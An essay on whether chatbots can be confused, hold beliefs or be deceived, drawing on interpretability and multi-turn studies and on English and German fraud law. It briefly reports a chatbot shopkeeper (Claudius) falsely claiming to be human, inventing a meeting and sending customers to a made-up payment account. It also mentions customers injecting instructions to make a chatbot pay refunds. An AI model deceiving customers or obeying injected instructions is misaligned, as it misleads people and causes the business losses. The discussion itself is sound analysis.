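A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake warrants even more suspicion. Claudius clearly explained why it had claimed to be a person, giving a motive and describing a meeting that had never happened. If the shop's chatbot tells Ana that it misread the second line of her record, she has no reason to believe this until someone checks the record and what the chatbot did with it.

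### Whether "quasi" hides too much

Congdon argues that the word "quasi-belief" can mislead. If a user tells a language model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse instantly, whereas a person's beliefs do not change when they are asked to play one. He concludes that a state one prompt can reverse is better understood as a prediction that depends heavily on context. He prefers to say that such systems "predict" and "steer". A reader who sees "quasi-belief" may expect something mostly like belief, and then make wrong predictions where the two differ.

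*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) provides material for a reply in its discussion of "quasi-assertion", assertion by a system that may lack beliefs and intentions. It suggests that whether a chatbot's state is strictly a belief might not matter to the theory. Anyone who thinks quasi-assertion passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way needs an independent reason, and the label neither provides one nor rules one out. Similarly, a defender of Chalmers can directly describe the differences between a chatbot's quasi-confusion and human confusion. The chatbot's quasi-confusion about Ana's orders may disappear in a new chat, while a confused human assistant could stay confused all afternoon.

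This reply is good as long as people describe the differences. "It predicted the lamp's date" would help Ana no more than "it quasi-confused my orders", and the first description leaves out the pattern that connects the wrong date with the cancellation. But she can't tell from the prefix "quasi-" which of her expectations about confused people will hold for the chatbot, so she has to check them separately. For example, she might expect that explaining the mistake once will correct it.

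### A lamp really cancelled

A different objection to fictionalism and the role-play view is that the confusion had a real effect. An actor playing Caesar doesn't die when he is stabbed with a banana, but Ana's lamp order really was cancelled. If only a make-believe assistant was confused, it is hard to see how its confusion could have changed a record in the shop's database.

Mallory can reply that props are real even when the things they stand for are not. The instruction that cancelled the lamp was a real line of text. The assistant's confusion belongs to the story Ana uses to follow what is going on, but the system that generates the props caused the cancellation. Similarly, in Project Vend, Claudius for a time told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The text of those instructions was real, even if the shopkeeper was a fictional character.

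This reply explains the cancellation, but only through what the software did. The confusion in the story therefore explains nothing unless it corresponds to something in the system. If the software merged the two orders, that merger explains why the lamp was cancelled, and the make-believe is only a convenient way of talking about it. If the software merely copied a number from the wrong line, the story of a confused assistant is misleading.

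Shanahan concedes part of the objection. He says that when a chatbot can make purchases and send emails on a user's behalf, there is little to distinguish role play from the real thing, since "real emails are sent". On his account, the shop's chatbot really did carry out a cancellation, even if it had no desires of its own, which makes it harder to say that only the character made the mistake. The more a chatbot can do without a person checking it, the less it helps the shop to say that only the character was confused.

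## What experiments on chatbots show about coherence and mix-ups

It is partly a question of fact whether the shop's software merged Ana's orders, copied from the wrong line or played someone who had merged them, and experiments on language models bear on it. None of these experiments measures feeling, so someone who thinks that confusion is always an experience can accept every result and still say that no chatbot has ever been confused. Experiments can support or weaken the other views.

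### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists require a system's statements and decisions to fit together well enough for an observer to predict some from others. Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine language models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

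The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case, each from a different prompt. Three prompts were questions about how likely something was, one to be answered with a number and two with a choice among five options. The other thirteen required a yes-or-no decision. Some of these decisions are equivalent but worded differently. One prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another is a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. In a third, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who maximises the expected result should answer yes to all three if the probability is above a third and no to all three if it is below.

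Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is ill. The chance of a yes rises with z according to

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and β is positive.

Together, α and β fix the value of z at which the model switches from no to yes, and β fixes how sharp the switch is. Suppose the switch comes at one third. With a β of 5, a model says yes 97% of the time when z is 0.5 and 3% of the time when z is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, the figures are 59% and 41%, so its decisions reveal little about what it supposedly believes. (These values of β are invented.)

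Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt on one set of cases, then tested predictions on held-out cases. They inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even for a type of decision and a domain left out of the fitting.

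Wording also affected weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision phrased differently. The strongest models showed little of this effect. The comparison may make some weak models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 outputs. That removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest.

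This is good evidence for the interpretationist's claim that some language models behave coherently enough for talk of belief to be useful. It also suggests that recent models could meet much of Schwitzgebel's standard for belief*, at least on questions like these. However, a simple risk calculator that worked out a probability and compared it with a threshold would get a perfect score for coherence, and few people think a calculator has beliefs. The language models are more impressive because they apply the same estimate to tasks described in ordinary language. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Searle would be such a sceptic, since the experiment doesn't test whether belief requires consciousness.

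The experiment also provides little direct evidence about mix-ups, because a model that had merged two patients' records could still give 16 answers about the merged patient that agree perfectly.

### Whose belief it is

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one run of it. They had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in words about a case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then drew five independent probability estimates from each passage. The passage typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a case, whereas it should have made no difference if the belief belonged entirely to the trained model. In a follow-up, answers that followed different passages had some value in predicting one another, but answers that shared a passage generally did so better.

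This fits Chalmers's suggestion that the thing people talk to is tied to a particular conversation. Two customers with the same pair of orders could get assistants with different beliefs about those orders, even though one model serves both. But the other half of the variation was among estimates that followed the same passage. That variation might be noise in reporting a settled belief, or there might have been no settled belief, as Congdon would probably suspect.

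### How a model keeps two things apart

Millikan's account requires a model to have separate internal states whose function is to track separate things. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these, alter them and see how the reply changes.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Alice lives, a model has to connect her with France. Feng and Steinhardt found that it does this with something like matching tags. The activations for "Alice" and "France" carry one tag, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. When they swapped the tags, the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the text hadn't changed. The closer together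 two tags were, the worse the model was at telling them apart.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies similar methods to stories in which characters know different things. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues traced the answer through several steps:

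1. The model marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story, so that Bob, the bottle and the beer are each marked as first of their kind.
2. It brings the marks for Bob and the bottle together at the word "beer".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their marks to find the matching bundle.
4. It then follows the bundle's mark back to the word "beer" and produces that word.

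The researchers checked each step by copying activations from a run on a different story into the original run. The answer changed as expected if the proposed steps were right. When the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another mark to record this and uses it to add what the observer has seen to the observer's beliefs.

The teleosemantic view left open whether training gives a model a general mechanism for tracking new items such as Ana's orders. The tags look like such a mechanism. They also let us describe a mix-up inside a chatbot fairly precisely. If the tags on Ana's two orders were the same or nearly the same, the chatbot would have lost its means of keeping the orders apart.

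*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models on ten tasks of this kind and found that locating an item by its position works well in short lists but becomes noisy for items in the middle of longer ones. Models compensate with other methods, such as using the content of the paired item. The failure is more like uncertainty about whether an item is sixth or seventh than a merging of the two items. A chatbot handling Ana's two orders should rarely have this trouble, while one handling thirty might have it often.

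A wrong reply may not come from a faulty internal record. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, trained a tool to read simple facts from a model's activations, such as "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist". When they made the model answer wrongly, for example by planting a misleading instruction in its text, the tool still recovered the right facts. A chatbot might therefore represent Ana's orders correctly and go wrong only in producing the reply. Millikan's diagnosis would not apply to that case, although Ana would see the same message.

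These results support the view that a mix-up is a failure to keep things apart, because they show that models have states that keep things apart and that damaging those states produces the expected errors. They don't count against Searle's view, since he could call the tags useful machinery and deny that they are about anybody. Unnsteinsson, too, would still need a reason to say that a model with matching tags *believes* that two orders are one. The experiments also used mostly short, artificial texts, and the researchers caused the errors themselves.

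### When a name seems familiar

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, traces a different internal cause of some invented answers in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends by default to say that it can't answer a question about a person. When a name is familiar, other internal signals suppress this tendency and let an answer through. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signals for Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he played chess.

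The signals can also misfire when researchers don't manipulate them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his.

The experiment suggests that a signal that normally separates names the model knows something about from names it doesn't failed to do so here. If training gave the signal that function, the model made an error in Millikan's sense by treating an unanswerable question as answerable. The experiment doesn't show that the model mixed Karpathy up with one of the real authors, since nobody found a single state standing for both men. Similarly, a shop assistant who recognises a customer's face and confidently greets her by the wrong name may or may not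 have taken her for someone else.

### Losing the thread

Chatbots can also lose track of a conversation, which is closer to disordered conduct than to a mix-up. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up 600 tasks that models usually receive in one message. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time.

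"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. When an instruction was split into pieces and given over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. To check whether splitting had lost or distorted information, the models were also given all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores then stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the loss came from spreading the task over a conversation. In a smaller experiment, two messages were enough to cause it.

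Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. Splitting the task made the good runs only somewhat worse, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points out of 100. They found that models guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, build on it even after new facts have made it wrong, and give too much weight to the first and last messages, and they attribute the drop in reliability to these behaviors.

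Forgetting can't explain all of this. When the simulated user repeated every fact in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with the original instruction. The final message contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies blur the difference between the user's requests and the model's own assumptions. That would be a mix-up of sources, much like the one in Hardy's compiler, which had no way to separate its user's authority from the company's. But they inferred this from transcripts and did not look for merged states.

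*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains the same drop differently, arguing that models have the ability to do the tasks but that there is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. Adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduces the loss considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a large improvement from training instead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from 44.7% to 71.7% on split tasks after learning to wait until it had all the information and then answer as it would have if everything had come in a single message.

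If such changes restore much of the score, the models were not simply incapable. The clinical sense of "confused" therefore fits quite well, with the model's performance on a single message as the equivalent of the patient's usual behaviour. The results are less useful for deciding whether a model has beliefs, because an interpretationist could say that it believes its early guess and sticks to it, while a critic could say that it just continues the preceding text.

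### Retests on newer models

The 15 models Laban tested are now old. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that his team repeated the tests on newer models and found a loss of 33% instead of 39%. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) went on to simulate users who reveal a detail late, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. After two changes of each type, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Task switches alone lowered it to 87.5%, compared with 96.0% for late details alone and 97.0% for revisions alone. Some models scored zero on a programming test in the same study, but at least some of them had used up their allowance of actions, which is a different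 failure from losing track.

Tack and colleagues also distinguished identifying what the user wants from acting on it. When they asked GPT 5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted, it answered correctly 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two task switches. In a test on writing database queries, they restated the correct current request for GPT 5.5 at every step. Its accuracy after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that supplying the correct final request helped but did not restore single-message performance. So a chatbot may be given the correct request and still act on an old one. Papineau and Shea suggested that a person may treat two things as the same for some purposes and not for others, and this looks like a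 possible example in a machine.

### The proposal that the user rejected

The result closest to a mix-up comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. In their example, a user working out the cost of four bags considers buying two instead, then decides against it, so the right answer is still the price of four. Chen and colleagues built 414 tasks like this in four domains and compared several versions of each. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

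| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| One message, with a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% |
| Split over several messages | 55.4% |
| Split, with a clarification that changes nothing | 51.0% |
| Split, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Split, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Mentioning an idea and then dropping it was enough to make the models less accurate, even within one message. Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that models got right in the plain split version but wrong after a rejected proposal. About 60% of these wrong answers contained the rejected content, a pattern the researchers call "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion".

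The models sometimes seem to lose the distinction between what the user has said and what the user still wants. A simpler explanation, that they use whichever number came last, predicts that accepted changes should cause no trouble, since the latest number is then the right one. But accepted changes also lowered accuracy, and about 31% of the new errors in that condition contained the old, replaced requirement. If Ana had asked whether she should send the lamp back too and then decided to keep it, these results suggest that her question alone would have made a mistake about the lamp more likely.

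Interpretationists can use this, because the description predicts which wrong answers will appear. It also resembles the kind of fault Millikan describes, because the model treats a discarded request as if it still applied. But the evidence is all behavioural, and several different internal processes could put a rejected number into an answer.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the set-up. In Chen and colleagues' test, splitting alone lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's arithmetic score by about 18 points. In Tack and colleagues' test, which drew on the same collection of problems, late details lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 3 points. The second test held back fewer details, which probably explains part of the difference. The users in all these tests were simulated, and they never got annoyed, repeated themselves or gave up. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the percentages don't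 show how often chatbots get confused in real use.

### Changed belief or role play

In many experiments on belief, researchers edit a model's context and watch what changes. Suppose the shop adds a line to its chatbot's instructions saying that every customer has exactly one open order. The chatbot then tells Ana that she has one order, although it has both records. Ana would read the same sentence whether the new line has changed the chatbot's belief, or the chatbot is playing along with a premise, or it is saying something it "knows" to be false because the instructions seem to demand it.

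Smith and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for examples of models lying. A common method is to establish what a model believes in one context, then put it in another and count any contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the model still holds the belief in the second context. To test that assumption, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen, and only strong evidence or rather contrived prompting made it stop.

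Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved quite differently with scenarios from MASK, a set of tests of honesty in language models. In one, the model is a secret agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. After MASK scenarios, the same invitation to stop role-playing nearly always made Gemini identify itself correctly. The larger models also tended to judge most MASK scenarios unlikely in real use, but found the Qwen instruction more plausible. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible statement can change what a model believes about itself, whereas an implausible one tends to make it play a role.

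They consider the objection that Gemini was only obeying its instructions. They reply that "Pretend you are Qwen" had a different effect, since Gemini then dropped the identity when invited to. This does not settle the matter, because an obedient model might treat "pretend" as starting a game that the user can end, and "you are Qwen" as a standing order. An invitation to stop role-playing would then not apply to that order. The test shows which statements a model treats as role play, but it may not show which ones the model believes.

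Claudius, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, kept claiming to be a person when employees challenged it. By this test, that would count as evidence that its belief had changed. But its persistence also fits the role-play view, because a story about a man whose colleagues doubt that he exists could easily continue in the same way.

Looking inside the model would help only up to a point. If its activations still kept orders 1041 and 1047 apart while it told Ana that she had only one, that would be strong evidence that it had not merged them. If the activations represented only one order, the chatbot might have accepted the shop's line as a fact or adopted it as the premise of a game, much as actors and novelists represent the facts of a story without believing them. Nobody has yet identified an internal difference in language models that reliably separates accepting a claim from adopting it as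 a premise.

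## Whether a machine can be deceived, in philosophy and in law

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot has accepted a claim or is only playing along with it. On the traditional definition, the customer in the false-claim case, whose kettle was intact, deceived the chatbot only if it came to believe the story. If it was playing the part of an obliging shop assistant, or has no beliefs at all, the customer lied without deceiving anyone, though the shop still lost the price of a kettle.

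Biologists studying insects and lawyers dealing with vending machines also have to decide whether something can be deceived without holding beliefs. Some definitions of deception therefore leave out belief, or define belief so that a machine can have it. Much of the law no longer considers whether the victim believed anything.

### Definitions based on behaviour

Ward and colleagues keep the traditional definition but define its terms by behaviour. They judge what an agent believes by how it acts and how it would have acted had it known the truth. Similarly, an agent intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already come about. The customer presumably would not have invented a breakage if the shop had already refunded the kettle, so the customer intended the refund.

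On this account, one agent deceives another if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief. The false-claim case seems to count as deception if the chatbot would have refused the refund had it known the kettle was fine.

Misleading someone by accident is not deception. In one example, a submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted to influence the other submarine's course, but not to send it the wrong way. In another, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire wants the player to believe the call, but also believes it. Similarly, a customer who says her kettle is broken when the socket is dead is not deceiving anyone, because she believes what she says.

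Because the definition concerns the victim's decision, it also covers a deceiver who doubts that machines have beliefs. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend to cause a false belief. A customer who is sure that chatbots believe nothing can hardly intend that, but can still intend to get a refund.

The definition treats belief as all or nothing, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge may be less precise than using degrees of belief. Accounts of deception from biology use probabilities instead.

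### Definitions based on signals

Females of some *Photuris* firefly species imitate the mating flashes of females in another genus, then eat the males that arrive. We can tell that the flashes misled the males without knowing what the males believed.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a mathematical account of deception in his book *Signals* (2010). A signal misinforms if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. It is deceptive if it does this systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The probabilities depend on how often senders use the signal in each situation, so the receiver doesn't need to have any opinion about them.

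Suppose that half the customers who contact the shop's chatbot about a kettle have a broken one (situation A) and half have an intact one (situation B). In A, 90% of customers write that the kettle arrived broken. In B, 10% write the same thing. Before the message, the probability of A is 50%. After it, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, or 90%.

The message raises the probability of a broken kettle from 50% to 90% and lowers the probability of an intact one from 50% to 10%. These changes are toward the truth if the kettle is broken, but the message misleads if it is intact. Skyrms measures such changes in bits, as the logarithm to base 2 of the new probability divided by the old one. The result is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.85 for a broken kettle and log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −2.32 for an intact one.

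Out of 100 customers, 45 send the message truthfully and 5 send it falsely. The lie works because most people who send the message are honest. If 90% of the customers with intact kettles sent it too, the probability would stay at 50%, and the shop would have no reason to take notice of it.

In the war game that Ward and colleagues describe, strong and weak signallers alike always defend, and the opponent never attacks. By their definition, a weak signaller deceives the opponent. By Skyrms's measure, the signal does not misinform, because the probability of facing a strong signaller is 90% both before and after the opponent sees the defence. Ward and colleagues compare what the opponent does with what it would do if it knew the truth, whereas Skyrms compares the probabilities before and after the signal. The weak signaller keeps the opponent ignorant without making it any worse informed, which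 is not obviously deception.

In *Deception: A Functional Account* (2018), Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte object to including benefit and loss in the definition of deception. They hold that a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, even if the deceiver does not directly gain and the target does not directly lose. That would make it easier to count it as deception when a customer lies to the chatbot out of curiosity and then declines the refund.

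All these definitions risk counting very simple devices as victims of deception. Suppose someone in a shared office holds an ice cube to the thermostat to get more heat. The thermostat receives a signal that usually means a cold room, the person with the ice cube benefits, and everyone else shares the bill. A biologist might call this deception, but an interpretationist has a reason to refuse, because a simple rule about temperature already predicts everything the thermostat does. If the definition doesn't require belief, we learn much less from "the customer deceived the chatbot" than we normally would from "the customer deceived the shop assistant".

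### The rule that a machine has no mind

In deception cases, English criminal law used to require proof that someone had been led to believe something false. *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, explains how this came about. Before 1968, prosecutors had to prove a "false pretence". The Theft Act 1968 replaced this with "deception", because the committee behind the change wanted to direct attention to the effect on the victim's mind. Prosecutors then had to show that the defendant had caused the false belief, and that the deception was at least one reason the person had handed something over.

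At paragraph 3.34, the Law Commission reasoned that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind and so cannot believe anything. Someone who obtained property by giving a machine false information would normally be guilty of theft, but someone who obtained a service that way might have committed no offence. The Commission thought this gap would become harder to defend as more businesses dealt with customers through websites and automated call centres.

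The case law was perhaps less definite. A published summary of *Davies v Flackett* (1973) gives the same reason why one cannot deceive a machine, but adds that this may not apply under the Theft Acts. The High Court cited that case in 2004, in *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison*. Holmes was awaiting extradition to Germany on suspicion of deception, and argued that there was too little evidence of conduct that would be an offence in England. In such a case, a rule about whether machines can be deceived can affect whether a court allows the extradition.

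In paragraph 3.34, the Commission assumes without argument that a machine has no mind. In 2002 it was thinking of ticket machines and websites, and few people would have disagreed. Searle would accept the premise for the shop's chatbot too. An interpretationist could accept the reasoning but reply that a chatbot that behaves coherently enough has beliefs, so the conclusion does not follow for every machine.

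### Shop staff who never considered the matter

English courts were more willing to find a belief when the victim was human. The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the unauthorised use of a cheque guarantee card in *Charles* (1977) and of a credit card in *Lambie* (1982). The issuer of such a card guarantees that the shop will be paid as long as staff follow the rules for accepting it, even if the customer has stolen the card or gone over the limit. Staff therefore have little reason to wonder whether the customer has permission to use it.

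The House of Lords nevertheless held that such a customer obtains the goods by deception. Presenting the card normally implies that the customer has the issuer's authority to use it, and the merchant would have refused the card if they had known otherwise. The court could assume that the merchant would have refused without direct evidence, because a merchant who knowingly accepted such a card would be taking part in a fraud on the issuer and would lose the right to payment.

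According to the Law Commission, many people found this reasoning artificial. Shop assistants tend not to think they have been deceived about a fact that doesn't interest them. An assistant who didn't know the law might admit in court that she would have accepted the card anyway, and the court would then have to acquit.

The shop could apply this test to its chatbot more directly than a court can apply it to a cashier, who can only say what she thinks she would have done. The shop can rerun the chatbot with the same messages, adding a line to the order record to show that the kettle arrived intact. If the chatbot now refuses to pay, it would have refused had it "known". An old vending machine is harder to test because it checks only features such as weight and size, which the foreign coin already shares with a valid one.

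Even if the chatbot passed the test, its case would differ from the cashier's. The cashier undoubtedly has beliefs about things like prices and customers, and the test attributes one more to her that she never consciously formed. Whether the chatbot has any beliefs at all is disputed. Ward and colleagues build the same counterfactual into their definition of belief, so they can treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks belief requires a conscious subject will think the test can only determine what a person believed.

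The card cases are still awkward for the Law Commission's position. If the law can call a cashier deceived because of what she would have done, then the absence of any thought about the matter cannot be the only reason nobody can deceive a machine.

### Offences that do not require a deceived victim

In 2000, the Law Commission proposed extending the meaning of "deception" to cover machines. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, inducing someone to accept a false document as genuine already included inducing a machine to respond to it as though it were genuine. By 2002, the Commission had decided that this wider meaning of deception was too artificial and would cause new difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims. It preferred an offence of obtaining services dishonestly, modelled on theft. Only one of the 28 responses to its earlier suggestion of a theft-like offence disagreed.

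The Commission also argued that the false information is not central to the wrong. If one person puts a foreign coin into a vending machine and another opens the machine with a screwdriver, the Commission thought it would be absurd to distinguish them on the ground that only the first makes a "misrepresentation" to the machine, since both steal the contents.

The customer who makes a false claim is more like the person with the coin. A customer who slipped an instruction into a message to make the chatbot pay, exploiting the weakness David C describes, would be more like the person with the screwdriver. But a chatbot differs from a vending machine because the shop installed it partly so that customers could say what was wrong with their goods. A lie abuses that arrangement in a way that a screwdriver doesn't, so the false information may matter more here than the Commission's example suggests.

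Parliament dealt with machines more explicitly in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) say that the gain or loss need not happen, and that it does not matter whether a merchant is deceived when someone misuses a credit card. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. The notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

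If the prosecution can prove dishonesty, the customer who makes the false claim is therefore guilty as soon as the message reaches the shop's system, whether the chatbot accepts the claim, rejects it or crashes before replying. Because the offence doesn't depend on the lie succeeding, the Act avoids the question of whether a machine has a mind that can be deceived. The notes don't suggest that a machine understands what people tell it. They compare a false statement made to software with one that is submitted to a postal system and never reaches a human being.

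German law avoids the problem differently. Its ordinary fraud offence, in section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires that a person be mistaken. In 1986, legislators added section 263a, on computer fraud, to cover cases in which no person is mistaken. It applies to someone who seeks an unlawful gain and damages another's property by influencing the result of a data-processing operation, for example by using incorrect data or using data without authorisation. This influence takes the place of the mistake. Unlike the English offence, the completed German offence requires that the lie affect the system and cause someone a loss.

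German courts still use the comparison with a human victim. When deciding whether someone used data without authorisation, they have often asked whether the same conduct would have deceived a person in the machine's place.

### A tax office that nobody had misled

In an English civil claim for deceit, the claimant still has to prove that the lie misled them. In the High Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the Danish tax authority, known as SKAT, sued over about £1.4 billion that it had paid out between 2012 and 2015 on 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds, none of them valid under Danish law. SKAT said that false statements in the claims had misled it into paying, but it lost the case.

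Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, describes SKAT's system as largely automated, but the judgment describes a clerk, Sven Nielsen, who worked mechanically. Nielsen had begun handling these refunds in the mid-1980s, and by 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the applicant had used the right form, that the figures were consistent, and that the claim included a document recording a dividend-related payment and evidence of the recipient's tax status. Then he put the claim through for payment. His job did not include thinking about what the documents showed or omitted about who had owned the shares.

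The judge, Mr Justice Andrew Baker, found that most of the alleged false statements were not in the documents. The one possible exception was that some agents' cover letters could suggest that a Danish company had withheld tax from the payment their client received, which was untrue. But Nielsen ignored the cover letters, and would have processed the claims in the same way if they had said nothing about tax.

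The judge thought that a claimant can rely on a statement even if no human reads it. He considered an online application in which ticking a box amounts to a statement and the software rejects any form without a tick. The statement induces the acceptance. The system's designers relied on such statements in advance, and each application it processes completes their reliance. He thought the same could be true of a clerk who only checks for the tick, even if the clerk has a wildly mistaken idea of what it means. The answer might change if the clerk got that mistaken idea from the person who set up the system.

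SKAT could have won on this basis, but it called no evidence about the reasons for its system's design. It argued that a system demanding these documents must have been meant to obtain the relevant statements. The judge found that SKAT knew the documents would not establish a right to a refund even if accurate, and realised it was very likely paying invalid claims. He described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". Sanjay Shah, one of the main defendants, had compared the Danish system to a street sign inviting people to help themselves. Shah has been convicted in Denmark, and the English judge found him dishonest in various ways, but that did not prove that anyone had misled SKAT.

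According to the Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025), SKAT's difficulty was that the alleged statements had not influenced its payments. The court did not blame SKAT for failing to spot a fraud, since a victim's carelessness is no defence to a fraud claim. The Court of Appeal may disagree. Dechert reports that SKAT obtained permission to appeal in January 2026 and that the hearing will be in March 2027.

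### What would have happened without the lie

SKAT also argued that Nielsen would have rejected the claims if somebody had told him that the clients did not own the shares. This resembles the reasoning in *Charles* and *Lambie*. The High Court asked instead what would have happened if nobody had made the alleged statement.

The two tests can give different results. A chatbot might refund anyone who asks unless something in the record counts against it. It would have refused if it had known that the customer's kettle was intact, so it passes the test from the card cases. But it would also have paid a customer who wrote only "I'd like a refund", so the lie about the breakage made no difference. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it seems to have believed that the kettle was broken even before the customer said so.

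A shop could measure this by running its chatbot many times on both messages. Suppose it pays 96% of the time when a customer falsely reports a breakage and 30% of the time when a customer gives no reason. (The figures are invented.) If reporting a breakage never makes a refund less likely, the report made the difference in about

(0.96 − 0.30) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 69%

of the refunds that followed such a report. Civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so this would help the shop. It would probably also want to show that it had set up the chatbot to respond to such reports because it trusted them. The best evidence might be quite dull, such as an instruction to refund customers whose goods arrive damaged and a few emails explaining the policy.

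That evidence would not explain how the trained model applies the instruction. The model may pay mainly because a customer sounds upset. Dechert warns that firms may struggle to prove reliance when they cannot explain how a system works. This seems a reasonable worry about a chatbot whose behaviour comes largely from training.

### A flaw in a platform and a price in a program

A person can also exploit software without telling it anything false. Avraham Eisenberg made $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that runs on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. He traded with himself to raise the price of a token, then borrowed against his inflated position. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation, but in May 2025 Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, set the convictions aside.

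Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) says that the ruling was based on a lack of evidence for false representations, so it need not mean that nobody can defraud a program. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, emphasizes the platform's missing rules. Mango Markets had no instructions or prohibitions about borrowing, no rule against manipulation, and no formal requirement that borrowers repay their loans or keep enough collateral. The court therefore found too little evidence that Eisenberg had told the platform anything false. DL News stressed that Mango was a self-executing protocol, and reported that Eisenberg could not have defrauded such a service by exploiting a design flaw when no terms of use ruled this out.

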